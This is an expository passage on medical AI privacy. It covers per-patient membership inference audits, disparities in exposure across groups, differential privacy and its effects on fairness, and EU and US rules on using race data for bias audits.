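Even if a hospital shares only the trained model, as the Michigan team did, membership inference may reveal whose records the developers used to train it. This is possible because a model often assigns the correct diagnosis a slightly higher probability for patients in its training data than for new ones.

### How to measure one patient's exposure

The most direct test compares models trained with a patient's records to models trained without them. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, did this for every patient in seven datasets:

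1. Train 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that each patient is in the training data of about 100 models.
2. Run a patient's record through all 200 models and note the probability p that each assigns to the correct diagnosis.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which follow a bell curve more closely.
4. Compute the attack's AUROC for that record as Φ((m₁ − m₀)/√(s₁² + s₀²)). Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained on the record, m₀ and s₀ are those for the other models, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.
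5. Give each patient the highest score among their records.

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen model trained on the record has higher confidence on it than a randomly chosen one trained without it.

Suppose models typically give a patient with a rare lung disease a 90% probability of that disease if they trained on her X-ray and 70% if they did not. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, the attack AUROC is Φ(1.35/0.71), or 0.97. For a patient with a common disease, the typical probabilities might be 90% and 89%, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker would detect the first patient's membership in the training set 65% of the time and the second's less than 2% of the time.

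Most earlier audits attacked one model and pooled the results across all patients, which can hide a few badly exposed patients. If ten of 1,000 patients have a score of 0.99 and the rest have 0.50, the average is 0.505.

Some patients score above 0.5 by chance, especially those with many records, because each record is another opportunity for a high score. Askari and Golnari, who used the same design, measured this effect by assigning patients to models at random after training. Only 1% of patients then scored above about 0.61, so chance cannot explain scores near 1.

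### What an attacker needs and what there is to learn

The scores show what an attacker could achieve if they knew both bell curves. A real attacker has to estimate the curves by training other models, called reference models, on similar data. One older attack needs more than 100 reference models, but a newer one needs only one or two.

Knolle and colleagues tried the newer attack on two public chest X-ray models, one trained on Stanford images and the other on Boston images. They used a single public model trained on Spanish X-rays as the reference. The attack, which runs on an ordinary computer, reached an AUROC of 0.61 against the Stanford model and 0.65 against the Boston model. However, the X-rays from outside each model's training data all came from the other hospital, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals rather than whether a patient was in the training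 data.

The attacker must also have the target's record, or much of it. This is a serious obstacle, and it limits what the attacker can learn, since someone with a patient's X-ray and diagnosis already knows a lot about them. But part of a record can be enough for some patients. In emergency department data, some remained highly exposed when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. In heart tracings, some were exposed by just one of the usual 12 leads.

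How much membership in the training data reveals about a patient depends on who else is in it. If a model was trained on everyone who had an X-ray at a large hospital, membership reveals little more than a visit there. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. Its training data contain only cancer patients, so anyone who can tell that a person's blood test was in the data learns that the person has cancer.

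Membership can also be easier to detect in such narrow datasets. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, attacked encoders for heart tracings and found the most leakage when the group of patients was small or came from a single institution. Here too, the people outside the training data came from other datasets, so differences in equipment may have helped the attack.

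Keeping the data at separate hospitals during training (federated learning) does not prevent these attacks, because they target the finished model.

### Near-perfect attacks on a few patients

The seven datasets in the audit by Knolle and colleagues cover images, heart tracings and health records. The last column shows how well a small network performed its medical task after training on half of the patients.

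| Dataset | Records | Patients | Diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 224,313 | 64,539 | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 377,110 | 65,379 | 0.851 |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 360,159 | 19,429 | 0.936 |
| FairVision (retinal images) | 28,542 | 28,542 | 0.817 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k (skin images) | 16,523 | Unknown | 0.872 |
| PTB-XL (heart tracings) | 21,799 | 18,869 | 0.916 |
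| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency records) | 418,007 | 201,213 | 0.815 |

In every dataset, the attack was close to perfect for a small number of patients, but its pooled result across all patients was barely different from guessing. The team had taken steps to prevent overfitting, so careless training is an unlikely explanation.

Larger models exposed more patients. No skin image had an attack AUROC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. The share of such images rose to one in 10,000 with a larger network, one in 1,000 with a vision transformer (a much larger type of network) and one in ten with the same transformer on higher-resolution images. The last increase was the largest and came with a change in resolution, so the number of parameters is only part of the cause.

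The larger networks were also much better at classifying the skin images, so a developer would have to give up accuracy to protect those patients. Knolle and colleagues explain this with the theory that a model can be accurate on rare cases only if it memorises its few examples of them. On Stanford's chest X-rays, however, the transformers exposed more patients than the smaller networks and were less accurate.

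### Exposure by race, insurance and disease

To compare groups, Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest attack scores and checked whether any group was overrepresented. In the emergency records, Medicaid patients appeared 126% more often than expected, Black patients 31% more often and patients with cancer 18% more often. A Medicaid patient's record therefore had about a 2.3% chance of being in the most exposed 1%.

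The differences were larger for mammograms. Images with a finding suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, and images of extremely dense breasts more than eight times as often. The models were trained to predict only breast density, without the tumour findings, so an unusual image can be exposed even if the label that makes it unusual was not used in training. The mammogram data also showed differences by race, but these probably reflect breast density.

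Many of these differences were highly significant, but the test counted records instead of patients, so the p-values are probably too small. The mammogram dataset has about 19 images per patient, so a few women could account for many of the most exposed images.

Group size explains part of the pattern. Most of the groups that were heavily overrepresented among the most exposed records made up less than 20% of their dataset. Across all comparisons, Knolle and colleagues found a weak to moderate negative correlation between a group's size and its overrepresentation. They do not report how much of the variation group size explains, but a correlation of −0.3 would account for 9% of it and one of −0.5 for 25%, so other causes probably matter more.

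The measure of excess also makes small groups stand out, because it divides the difference between the observed and expected numbers by the square root of the expected number. If 900 and 100 are expected in two groups and 850 and 150 are observed, the large group scores −1.7 and the small one +5.

Small groups might be more exposed because each patient has more influence on what the model learns about the group. If a model learned only the average of each group, one patient would determine a tenth of the result in a group of ten but a thousandth in a group of 1,000. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) derive the same relationship for more general models, where removing a patient changes the prediction for that patient by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. The derivation assumes that the model learns about each group more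 or less separately, which is less plausible for groups whose X-rays look alike.

### Whether bias and exposure have one cause

Demographic encoding is a possible explanation for both problems. If an embedding reveals a patient's race, a model can use race as a shortcut, and an attacker may single out the patient more easily. If so, removing the demographic information would make the model both fairer and more private.

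Askari and Golnari tested this on the three encoders described earlier. They kept each encoder fixed and trained 200 small classifiers, called heads, on its embeddings. For each patient, they compared the attack score with how confidently a linear probe identified the patient's sex, race or age group. They adjusted for the patient's number of images and findings, how unusual the embedding was and the size of the patient's group.

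In the Stanford data, all 72 correlations between encoding and exposure were within 0.035 of zero. In the NIH data, six of 28 were too large to count as zero. All six involved age and were negative (−0.09 to −0.15), so patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less exposed. Concept erasure, which had narrowed the age gap in underdiagnosis, did not reduce exposure. With RAD-DINO and the larger head, the attack AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Because the erasure was incomplete, this does not show what complete removal would do.

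The type of head mattered far more. The larger head was a network with 512 hidden units. The table shows results for Stanford X-rays.

| Encoder | Head | Diagnostic AUROC | Attack AUROC, pooled | Patients with an attack AUROC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | Larger | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2 | Linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6% |
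| DINOv2 | Larger | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO | Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO | Larger | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

With RAD-DINO, the larger head put most patients at high risk without improving diagnosis. Training time mattered as much as head size. When the team trained the same head for five passes through the data instead of 30, the attack AUROC was 0.694, the same as for the linear head, and the diagnostic AUROC was still 0.770. Developers who use a fixed encoder can therefore greatly reduce exposure with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, although shorter training lowered BiomedCLIP's diagnostic AUROC by 0.02 on the NIH images.

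These results are consistent with the finding that small groups are more exposed, because Askari and Golnari adjusted for group size. A patient from a small group may be exposed because the data contain few similar patients, whether or not the embedding clearly shows her race. The team found that patients with many findings, rare findings or unusual embeddings were more exposed. But the measured characteristics together explained only 7% to 30% of the differences between patients when the score did not depend on a patient's most exposed image.

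The evidence is therefore against demographic encoding as a shared cause, but a scarcity of data from a group may contribute to both problems. It can make a model less accurate for that group, as Larrazabal and colleagues found, and make the group's records easier to detect. Scarcity cannot explain performance gaps with other causes, such as a faulty oximeter or a label based on cost, so a hospital that has corrected one problem still has to test for the other.

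### Tests of memorisation in health-record models

Models that generate data can also expose patients. One trained on health records can predict a patient's next diagnoses, tests and drugs from the earlier ones, and it might reproduce a real patient's history.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested such a model in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. They trained the model, EHRMamba2, on MIMIC-IV, gave it the start of a patient's record without any code for the sensitive condition, and checked whether it predicted that condition. The table shows the AUROC for three types of diagnosis.

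| Information given to the model | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic details such as age | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |

Age alone revealed little, and predictions improved as the model received more of the record. A good doctor would also guess better with more information, so this improvement does not prove memorisation. The model predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else in the record, which Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged as possible memorisation.

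To follow up such cases, they changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the model may have memorised that individual. In the two cases they show, predictions were similar for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the patient's record, as in the audit of diagnostic models. If the retrained model still predicted alcohol abuse, it could not have learned to do so from that record.

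The team also tried membership inference on 10,000 samples and found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data. This is only partly reassuring, because the result is pooled, and pooled results hid the most exposed patients in the seven-dataset audit.

For patients with a diagnosis or procedure code that appeared only once in the training data, Tonekaboni and colleagues gave the model the patient's age and that code. Two cases raised concern, but in both the code itself pointed to the sensitive condition. One code was for dependence on sedatives, from which anyone could infer substance abuse. The team also recommends separate tests for patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset and are easier to identify if information leaks.

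### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the finished model. Suppose two datasets differ by a single record. Training is differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes S:

P(outcome in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, usually less than one divided by the number of records. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% can detect at most 2.7% of members. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 3,000, and the formula no longer rules out a nearly perfect attack. Real attacks usually do much worse than the formula allows, so a large ε may still give some protection in practice.

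Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, describe the usual method, which changes how a network learns from each batch of records:

1. Draw a random batch from the training data.
2. For each record, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the network to reduce its error on that record.
3. Clip long gradients by multiplying each gradient by C divided by its length, or by 1 if that is smaller, where C is a chosen limit.
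4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Adjust the network, then repeat with a new batch while keeping count of the total epsilon.

With C set to 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 4 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. This limits each record's influence, and the noise hides the rest.

Clipping and added noise can both harm rare groups. Suppose a batch has 90 records from a common group, with gradients of length 1, and 10 from a rare group, with gradients of length 4 because the network still makes large errors on them. The rare group contributes 31% of the total gradient length before clipping, and 10% after each gradient is clipped to a maximum length of 1. If the noise added to the clipped total has a standard deviation of 10, it is as large as the rare group's contribution and a ninth of the common group's.

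*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a simple type of network. It derives an upper limit on a group's error. The part of this limit due to privacy noise doubles if the group's share of the data halves, and it also grows if the group's distinguishing features are faint compared with the noise. Developers often train on public data first to reduce the loss of accuracy, but Xu and Chen show that this helps less when the public data differ from the private data.

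Knolle and colleagues confirmed that private training lowers attack scores and that smaller epsilons lower them further. But at an epsilon of 1, some patients' exposure exceeded the formula's limit for a single record. The guarantee covered individual records, and many patients had several. For a woman with 19 mammograms, an epsilon of 1 per image adds up to as much as 19. Full protection requires a limit for each patient, which means adding more noise for the same epsilon.

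### Whether private training harms some groups more

In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that private training lowered accuracy most for underrepresented groups, in tasks such as classifying faces and judging the sentiment of tweets. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work and later studies, which found unequal harm even when privacy protection was weak or groups differed only slightly in size. An overrepresented group can also lose more accuracy if its data are complex and produce larger gradients.

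Moderate privacy protection often preserves overall accuracy in medical imaging, but there is less evidence on how it affects different patient groups. The table gives results from the review by Mohammadi and colleagues.

| Task and measure | No privacy | Moderate privacy | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 0.897 | 0.874 (ε = 7.9) | 0.840 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT, AUROC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8.0) | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) |
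| Speech disorders, accuracy | 99.1% | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin images, accuracy | 69.1% | 61.2% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

Only five of the 74 studies in the review examined patient groups, mostly by age and sex. One of them is the chest X-ray study in the table, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*, whose title suggests a better outcome than in 2019. In the speech study, however, private training affected some age groups disproportionately. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the data and the task, and that private training can widen gaps unless developers counteract it. There are too few studies, particularly on race, to assume that the 2019 finding doesn't apply to medical images.

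De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the unequal harm arises mainly because developers reuse training settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for a model trained without privacy protection. Demelius and colleagues tested this with an epsilon of 5 on five datasets about people and one of handwritten digits, none of them medical. When they reused the non-private settings, private training widened the accuracy gap in four of the six. Choosing new settings for the private model raised overall accuracy in all six, but it narrowed the gap in only two of those four and removed the added gap in only one.

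The results also depended on the measure. In a dataset on income, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUROC, while in one on employment it widened the gap in AUROC but not in accuracy. Tuning is therefore worthwhile, but each group's results still need checking. Tuning can also weaken privacy, because the chosen settings can reveal something about the data used to choose them.

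### What fairness remedies do to privacy

Methods for reducing bias change how a model learns from each group, so they can also change which patients it exposes. For instance, giving a small group more weight increases each member's influence on the model. But it can also help the model learn the group's general pattern and depend less on individual records.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested five remedies on six public datasets and a synthetic one in July 2026. No remedy consistently raised or lowered exposure. Imposing a fairness constraint during training gave the largest reduction for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly with single trees and neural networks. Adjusting predictions after training made the attack little better than guessing, but the model's accuracy fell unpredictably, sometimes for the larger groups and sometimes for the smaller ones. The smallest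 groups generally remained the most exposed with every remedy.

The remedies changed overall accuracy by no more than about three percentage points, but changed accuracy for individual groups by up to 33 points.

Adding differential privacy reduced the attack's success almost to chance for most groups, but accuracy again changed unevenly across groups. The only health dataset was MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, in which the team grouped people by race and by the outcome the model had to predict. With a private random forest and no fairness remedy, accuracy among people with one outcome fell by 33 points for White people and 25 points for others. Among people with the opposite outcome, it rose by 5 points for White people and 2 points for others. The private model therefore predicted the second outcome more often for both racial groups, and a different decision threshold might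 recover some of the lost accuracy.

White people had the larger loss in this dataset, so private training does not always cause the largest loss for minorities. These experiments used only tabular data and fairly simple models, and they do not show how the same remedies would affect exposure in a model that combines scans and notes.

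## Holding sensitive data in order to test for bias

Every comparison by race in the previous sections depended on someone having recorded each patient's race. The same entry can harm the patient if it reaches the wrong people, so privacy rules push hospitals to keep little of it. The conflict rests on three premises:

1. To measure a gap between groups, an auditor has to know which group each patient belongs to.
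2. Membership of some groups is sensitive, because others could use it against the patient.
3. Whoever holds sensitive data should collect and keep no more than a stated purpose requires.

If all three hold without exception, hospitals that best protect patient privacy are the least able to test their models for bias. But each has exceptions. An auditor can estimate race or compute totals without seeing any patient's entry. Most patients mind a record of their age less than a record of their ethnicity. Testing for bias can also be a stated purpose, an approach European law now takes.

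### Whether to collect the data at all

The best argument for recording patients' race is that, without it, a hospital may have a model that treats racial groups differently and no way to find out. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that an algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs only because the hospital had recorded race, which the algorithm did not use. Deleting race from the record also doesn't stop a model from using it, since neural networks can recognise it in an X-ray.

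Patients who fear misuse of their data can point to precedents. Dutch population registers recorded religion before 1940, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. In June 2025, the US agency that runs Medicaid gave immigration authorities personal data on people enrolled in the programme. A hospital can promise to use ethnicity data only for audits, but it can't bind a later government or prevent every data theft.

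Supporters of collecting race data argue that American hospitals already hold it, so an audit adds little privacy risk, particularly if the hospital stores race apart from the rest of the record. This argument is weaker in countries such as France and Germany, where hospitals do not routinely record ethnicity and an audit would create a new record of it. Patients can also object that recording their race does not help them unless the hospital uses it to find and correct disparities, and not all hospitals check their models for bias.

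Fear also makes the audit less accurate when it leads patients to withhold their ethnicity. Suppose a group has 200 ill patients, of whom 100 state their ethnicity and 100 refuse. The model detects the illness in 85 of those who answered and 65 of those who refused, perhaps because people who distrust the hospital also come in later. The auditor can only count those who answered, so the measured sensitivity is 85%, while the true figure for the group is 75%.

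One sensible compromise is to collect sensitive data from fewer patients. An audit needs only a few hundred ill patients per group, so a large hospital could ask a random sample instead of everyone. For a small group, however, the sample may have to include every member.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including health data and data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and income are not special categories, but a bias audit by sex still uses diagnoses, which are health data. Hospitals can usually rely on exceptions for care, public health or research to use diagnoses. Using ethnicity data is harder to justify because treatment seldom requires it.

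Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, examines this clash between data protection and non-discrimination law. The paper covers Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, which let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

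Anyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet all six of its conditions, as well as the rest of the GDPR.

| Condition | Consequence for a clinical audit |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The auditor has to consider less sensitive data first |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and staff cannot copy the ethnicity column into other projects |
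| (c) Strict, documented access for authorised people only | The hospital logs who opens the file |
| (d) No transmission to other parties, and no access by them | The hospital cannot simply send the file to the manufacturer |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A later audit may need new data |
| (f) Written reasons why the data were strictly necessary and other data would not do | The hospital needs its justification on file |

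Two of these conditions make good auditing harder. Hospitals with few patients from some groups can measure a gap only by pooling data, but condition (d) stops them from sharing the patients' ethnicity under this article. Condition (e) is a problem because a corrected gap can return after a software update. A hospital could argue that ongoing monitoring counts as bias detection, but the article does not settle this.

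The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and extends to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. A hospital that buys an X-ray model can therefore test it on its own patients instead of relying on the manufacturer's figures. In these added cases, the processing must be strictly necessary to address a bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Missing more pneumonia in one group than in others is clearly such a bias. This part of the article only gives permission, and the European Union added a sentence clarifying that it creates no duty to look for bias.

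The safeguards are essentially those of Article 10(5), but the new article already applies, while the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet. Manufacturers can therefore test their products before the law requires it.

Data protection authorities asked for a narrower rule than the European Commission's draft in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 1/2026* (January 2026). The EDPS, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies accepted that undetected bias can harm people, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. They were concerned that the draft opened sensitive data to the providers and users of any AI system. They asked lawmakers to allow this only where it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious", as Mondaq reports.

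They got most of what they asked for. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission's draft had required only that the processing be "necessary", and Parliament and the Council changed this to "strictly necessary". The final article has no separate test of seriousness, but its list of harms that a bias must be likely to cause has some of the same effect. The difference is probably small for clinical models, since a missed illness is serious by any standard.

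### The date for medical devices

Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the date for high-risk systems that are medical devices has been postponed to 2 August 2028. The original date was August 2027. The date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, has been postponed to 2 December 2027. A triage tool that is also a medical device falls into both classes and may have to meet the earlier date.

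Even in August 2028, many devices will be exempt. If a manufacturer lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An X-ray model sold to private clinics in 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the bias checks that the Act will require of new products.

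In their current form, the duties may also never apply to devices. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that the matching parts of the AI Act can be limited. A second, much broader proposal from December 2025 would move the device laws to a different section of the Act's Annex I. This would free AI devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later adopts specific rules, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on this reform. On the day of the vote, 3 December 2026, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

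The move would also affect audits. Under Article 2(2) of the Act, only a few provisions apply to high-risk systems in products under that other section, and Article 4a is not one of them. Unless the final reform adds it back, manufacturers would lose the permission to use ethnicity data along with the duty to test for bias. Hospitals that use these devices would lose the permission too, and both would need another exception in the GDPR, such as the patient's explicit consent.

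### Rules in the United States

American hospitals face fewer legal obstacles to testing for bias. HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records to assess and improve the quality of care without asking each patient for permission, and it does not restrict the use of data on race more than the rest of the record. But federal rules do little to make anyone test for bias.

The federal rule described earlier, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, forbids discrimination through any patient care decision tool. But its duty to identify risky tools covers only those that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. A network that reads only X-rays has no such input, so the duty does not cover it, even if its embeddings reveal race. The rule also does not require hospitals to compute error rates by group. Enforcement may be weak as well, because an executive order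 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to rules against disparate impact. Disparate impact means harm to one group from a practice that looks neutral, and most gaps in this field are of that kind.

Since January 2025, transparency rules have required developers of certified health record systems to show users specified information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they assessed fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed to remove this requirement. Without it, a hospital would have to obtain the information by contract, as Runquist advises.

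In January 2025, the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance that recommends reporting an AI device's performance by subgroups such as race, sex and age. An American manufacturer can usually get the data but may choose not to report the results, while a European one may need a written legal justification to record ethnicity at all.

### Estimating race from a name and address

If nobody recorded race, an auditor can estimate it. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census figures to estimate a patient's race from her surname and neighbourhood. If half of the people with her surname are Black and half are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White one to live in her neighbourhood, the odds that she is Black are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each racial group. It is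 worse at distinguishing Black from White Americans than at identifying some other groups, because Black and White Americans share many surnames.

Errors in estimating patients' groups usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the model finds 90% of ill patients in group A and 70% in group B. Of the ill patients the method places in group A, 90% belong there, and of those it places in group B, 75% do. The auditor then measures 88% for group A and 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 90%, or 75%, for group B, so the gap appears to be 13 points instead of 20. An auditor who knows the method's error rates can correct for this, provided the errors are unrelated to how well the model works.

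Errors in inferring patients' race are often related to how well the model performs, because the method relies on addresses. Suppose group A has 900 ill patients, of whom the model finds 90%. Group B has 100 ill patients in segregated neighbourhoods, where the model finds 60%, and 100 in mixed neighbourhoods, where it finds 80%. If the method wrongly assigns the patients in mixed neighbourhoods to group A, the measured sensitivities are 89% for group A and 60% for group B. The measured gap is then 29 points, while the true gap is 20. Without some patients whose race is known, the auditor can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

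Estimating patients' ethnicity doesn't remove the privacy problem either. It requires names and addresses, which hospitals delete when they de-identify records. It also assigns an ethnicity to people who may have chosen not to state one. And it doesn't avoid the EU's rules on sensitive data, since the Court of Justice held in 2022 that information from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait is itself sensitive data.

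### Totals without shared records

An audit needs only a few totals for each group, such as how many patients were ill and how many of those the model missed. Auditors can obtain these totals without anyone seeing both a patient's ethnicity and the rest of the record.

A trusted third party is the simplest arrangement. An independent body holds the patients' ethnicities under code numbers, receives the model's results under the same codes and returns only the totals. This keeps ethnicities from the manufacturer and names from the independent body. But data could also leak from that body, and condition (d) of Article 4a may prevent the hospital from using it. The GDPR distinguishes outside parties from contractors that process data on a hospital's behalf, so a contractor might be acceptable, although Article 4a does not define "other parties". Moving the model instead of the data is safer.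 The manufacturer installs its model at the hospital, which runs the comparison and sends back a table.

Encryption can replace some of this trust. Certain methods allow addition on encrypted numbers:

1. A registry that knows each patient's ethnicity encrypts a 1 for every member of group B and a 0 for everyone else.
2. An auditor who knows which ill patients the model missed adds up the encrypted numbers for those patients, without being able to read them.
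3. The registry decrypts the total, say 14, and learns nothing about which patients it includes.

Hospitals can pool their results in a similar way by splitting their counts into random pieces. Suppose three hospitals missed 4, 7 and 3 patients from a group. The first splits its 4 into random pieces, such as 61, −38 and −19, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other two do the same. Each hospital then announces the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to 14, but no hospital learns another's count unless two of them collude. Each patient's ethnicity stays at the hospital that recorded it, so this may be the best way to study small groups under Article 4a, although a regulator would have to confirm that sharing random pieces of a total is not transmitting patient data.

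Protected computation requires additional software and expertise. It also can't detect bad inputs, because nobody can inspect the records when a total seems odd. It hides only the intermediate steps, not the result, so if the auditor in the encrypted example selected a single patient, the "total" would reveal that patient's ethnicity.

### Synthetic patients

Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. Because condition (a) of Article 4a mentions them, a European auditor has to explain why they would not be enough. In most audits this is easy to explain. Suppose an oximeter reads two points too high on darker skin, and the generator was trained on records of mostly light-skinned patients. The generator may give every artificial patient the average relationship between reading and illness. An audit of the artificial patients would then find no gap, even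 though the clinical model underestimates the risk of real patients with darker skin.

An auditor can learn whether the generator has preserved a gap only by measuring that gap in real patients, which requires the sensitive data. Like other models, a generator can also memorise people from small groups. Synthetic records are still useful for developing and testing the audit software, so that staff open the real data only once and briefly.

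### Noise in published results

Even a table of totals can expose a patient. Suppose a hospital reports that its model missed 7 of 20 ill Native American patients, then adds one late record and reports 8 of 21. Anyone who knows whose record arrived late learns that she was ill and that the model missed her.

Differential privacy, described earlier for training, can prevent this if the hospital adds random noise to each count before publishing it. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the hospital can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, in which a value x has the density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|) and the standard deviation is √2/ε. At an epsilon of 0.5, one patient's presence changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 cases.

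The noise is the same for every group, but its effect on sensitivity depends on the number of ill patients. The table assumes that this number is public and that the true sensitivity is 80%.

| Ill patients in the group | Standard deviation from the noise | Standard error from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 points | 8.9 points |
| 200 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 0.14 points | 0.9 points |

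The protection adds almost no uncertainty to the results for the largest group, but for the smallest it adds more than sampling does. If the model missed 4 of the 20 patients, 95% of published counts would lie between −2 and 10, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 50% and an impossible 110%. The audit is therefore least useful for patients in the smallest groups, who most need protection because so few others share their details.

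Publishing more tables makes this worse. Each patient is counted once in each of the tables for race, sex, age and insurance, so four tables at an epsilon of 0.5 add up to a total of 2. To keep the total at 0.5, the hospital would have to use an epsilon of 0.125 for each table. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 11.3 cases, or 57 percentage points of sensitivity for the group of 20.

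Pooling helps if the hospitals combine their counts before adding noise. Suppose ten hospitals each have 20 ill patients from the group. If each hospital adds noise to its own count, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 8.9 cases, or 4.5 percentage points for the 200 patients. If they first combine their counts by the method of random pieces and add noise once, the standard deviation is 2.8 cases, or 1.4 percentage points.

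A hospital's own auditors are already authorised to see the records, so they can use exact counts, without added noise, to decide whether to change a threshold or stop using a model. For publication, a hospital that sees 20 such patients a year could wait five years and release a single figure for 100 patients. The noise in that figure would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but the hospital may have replaced the model by then.
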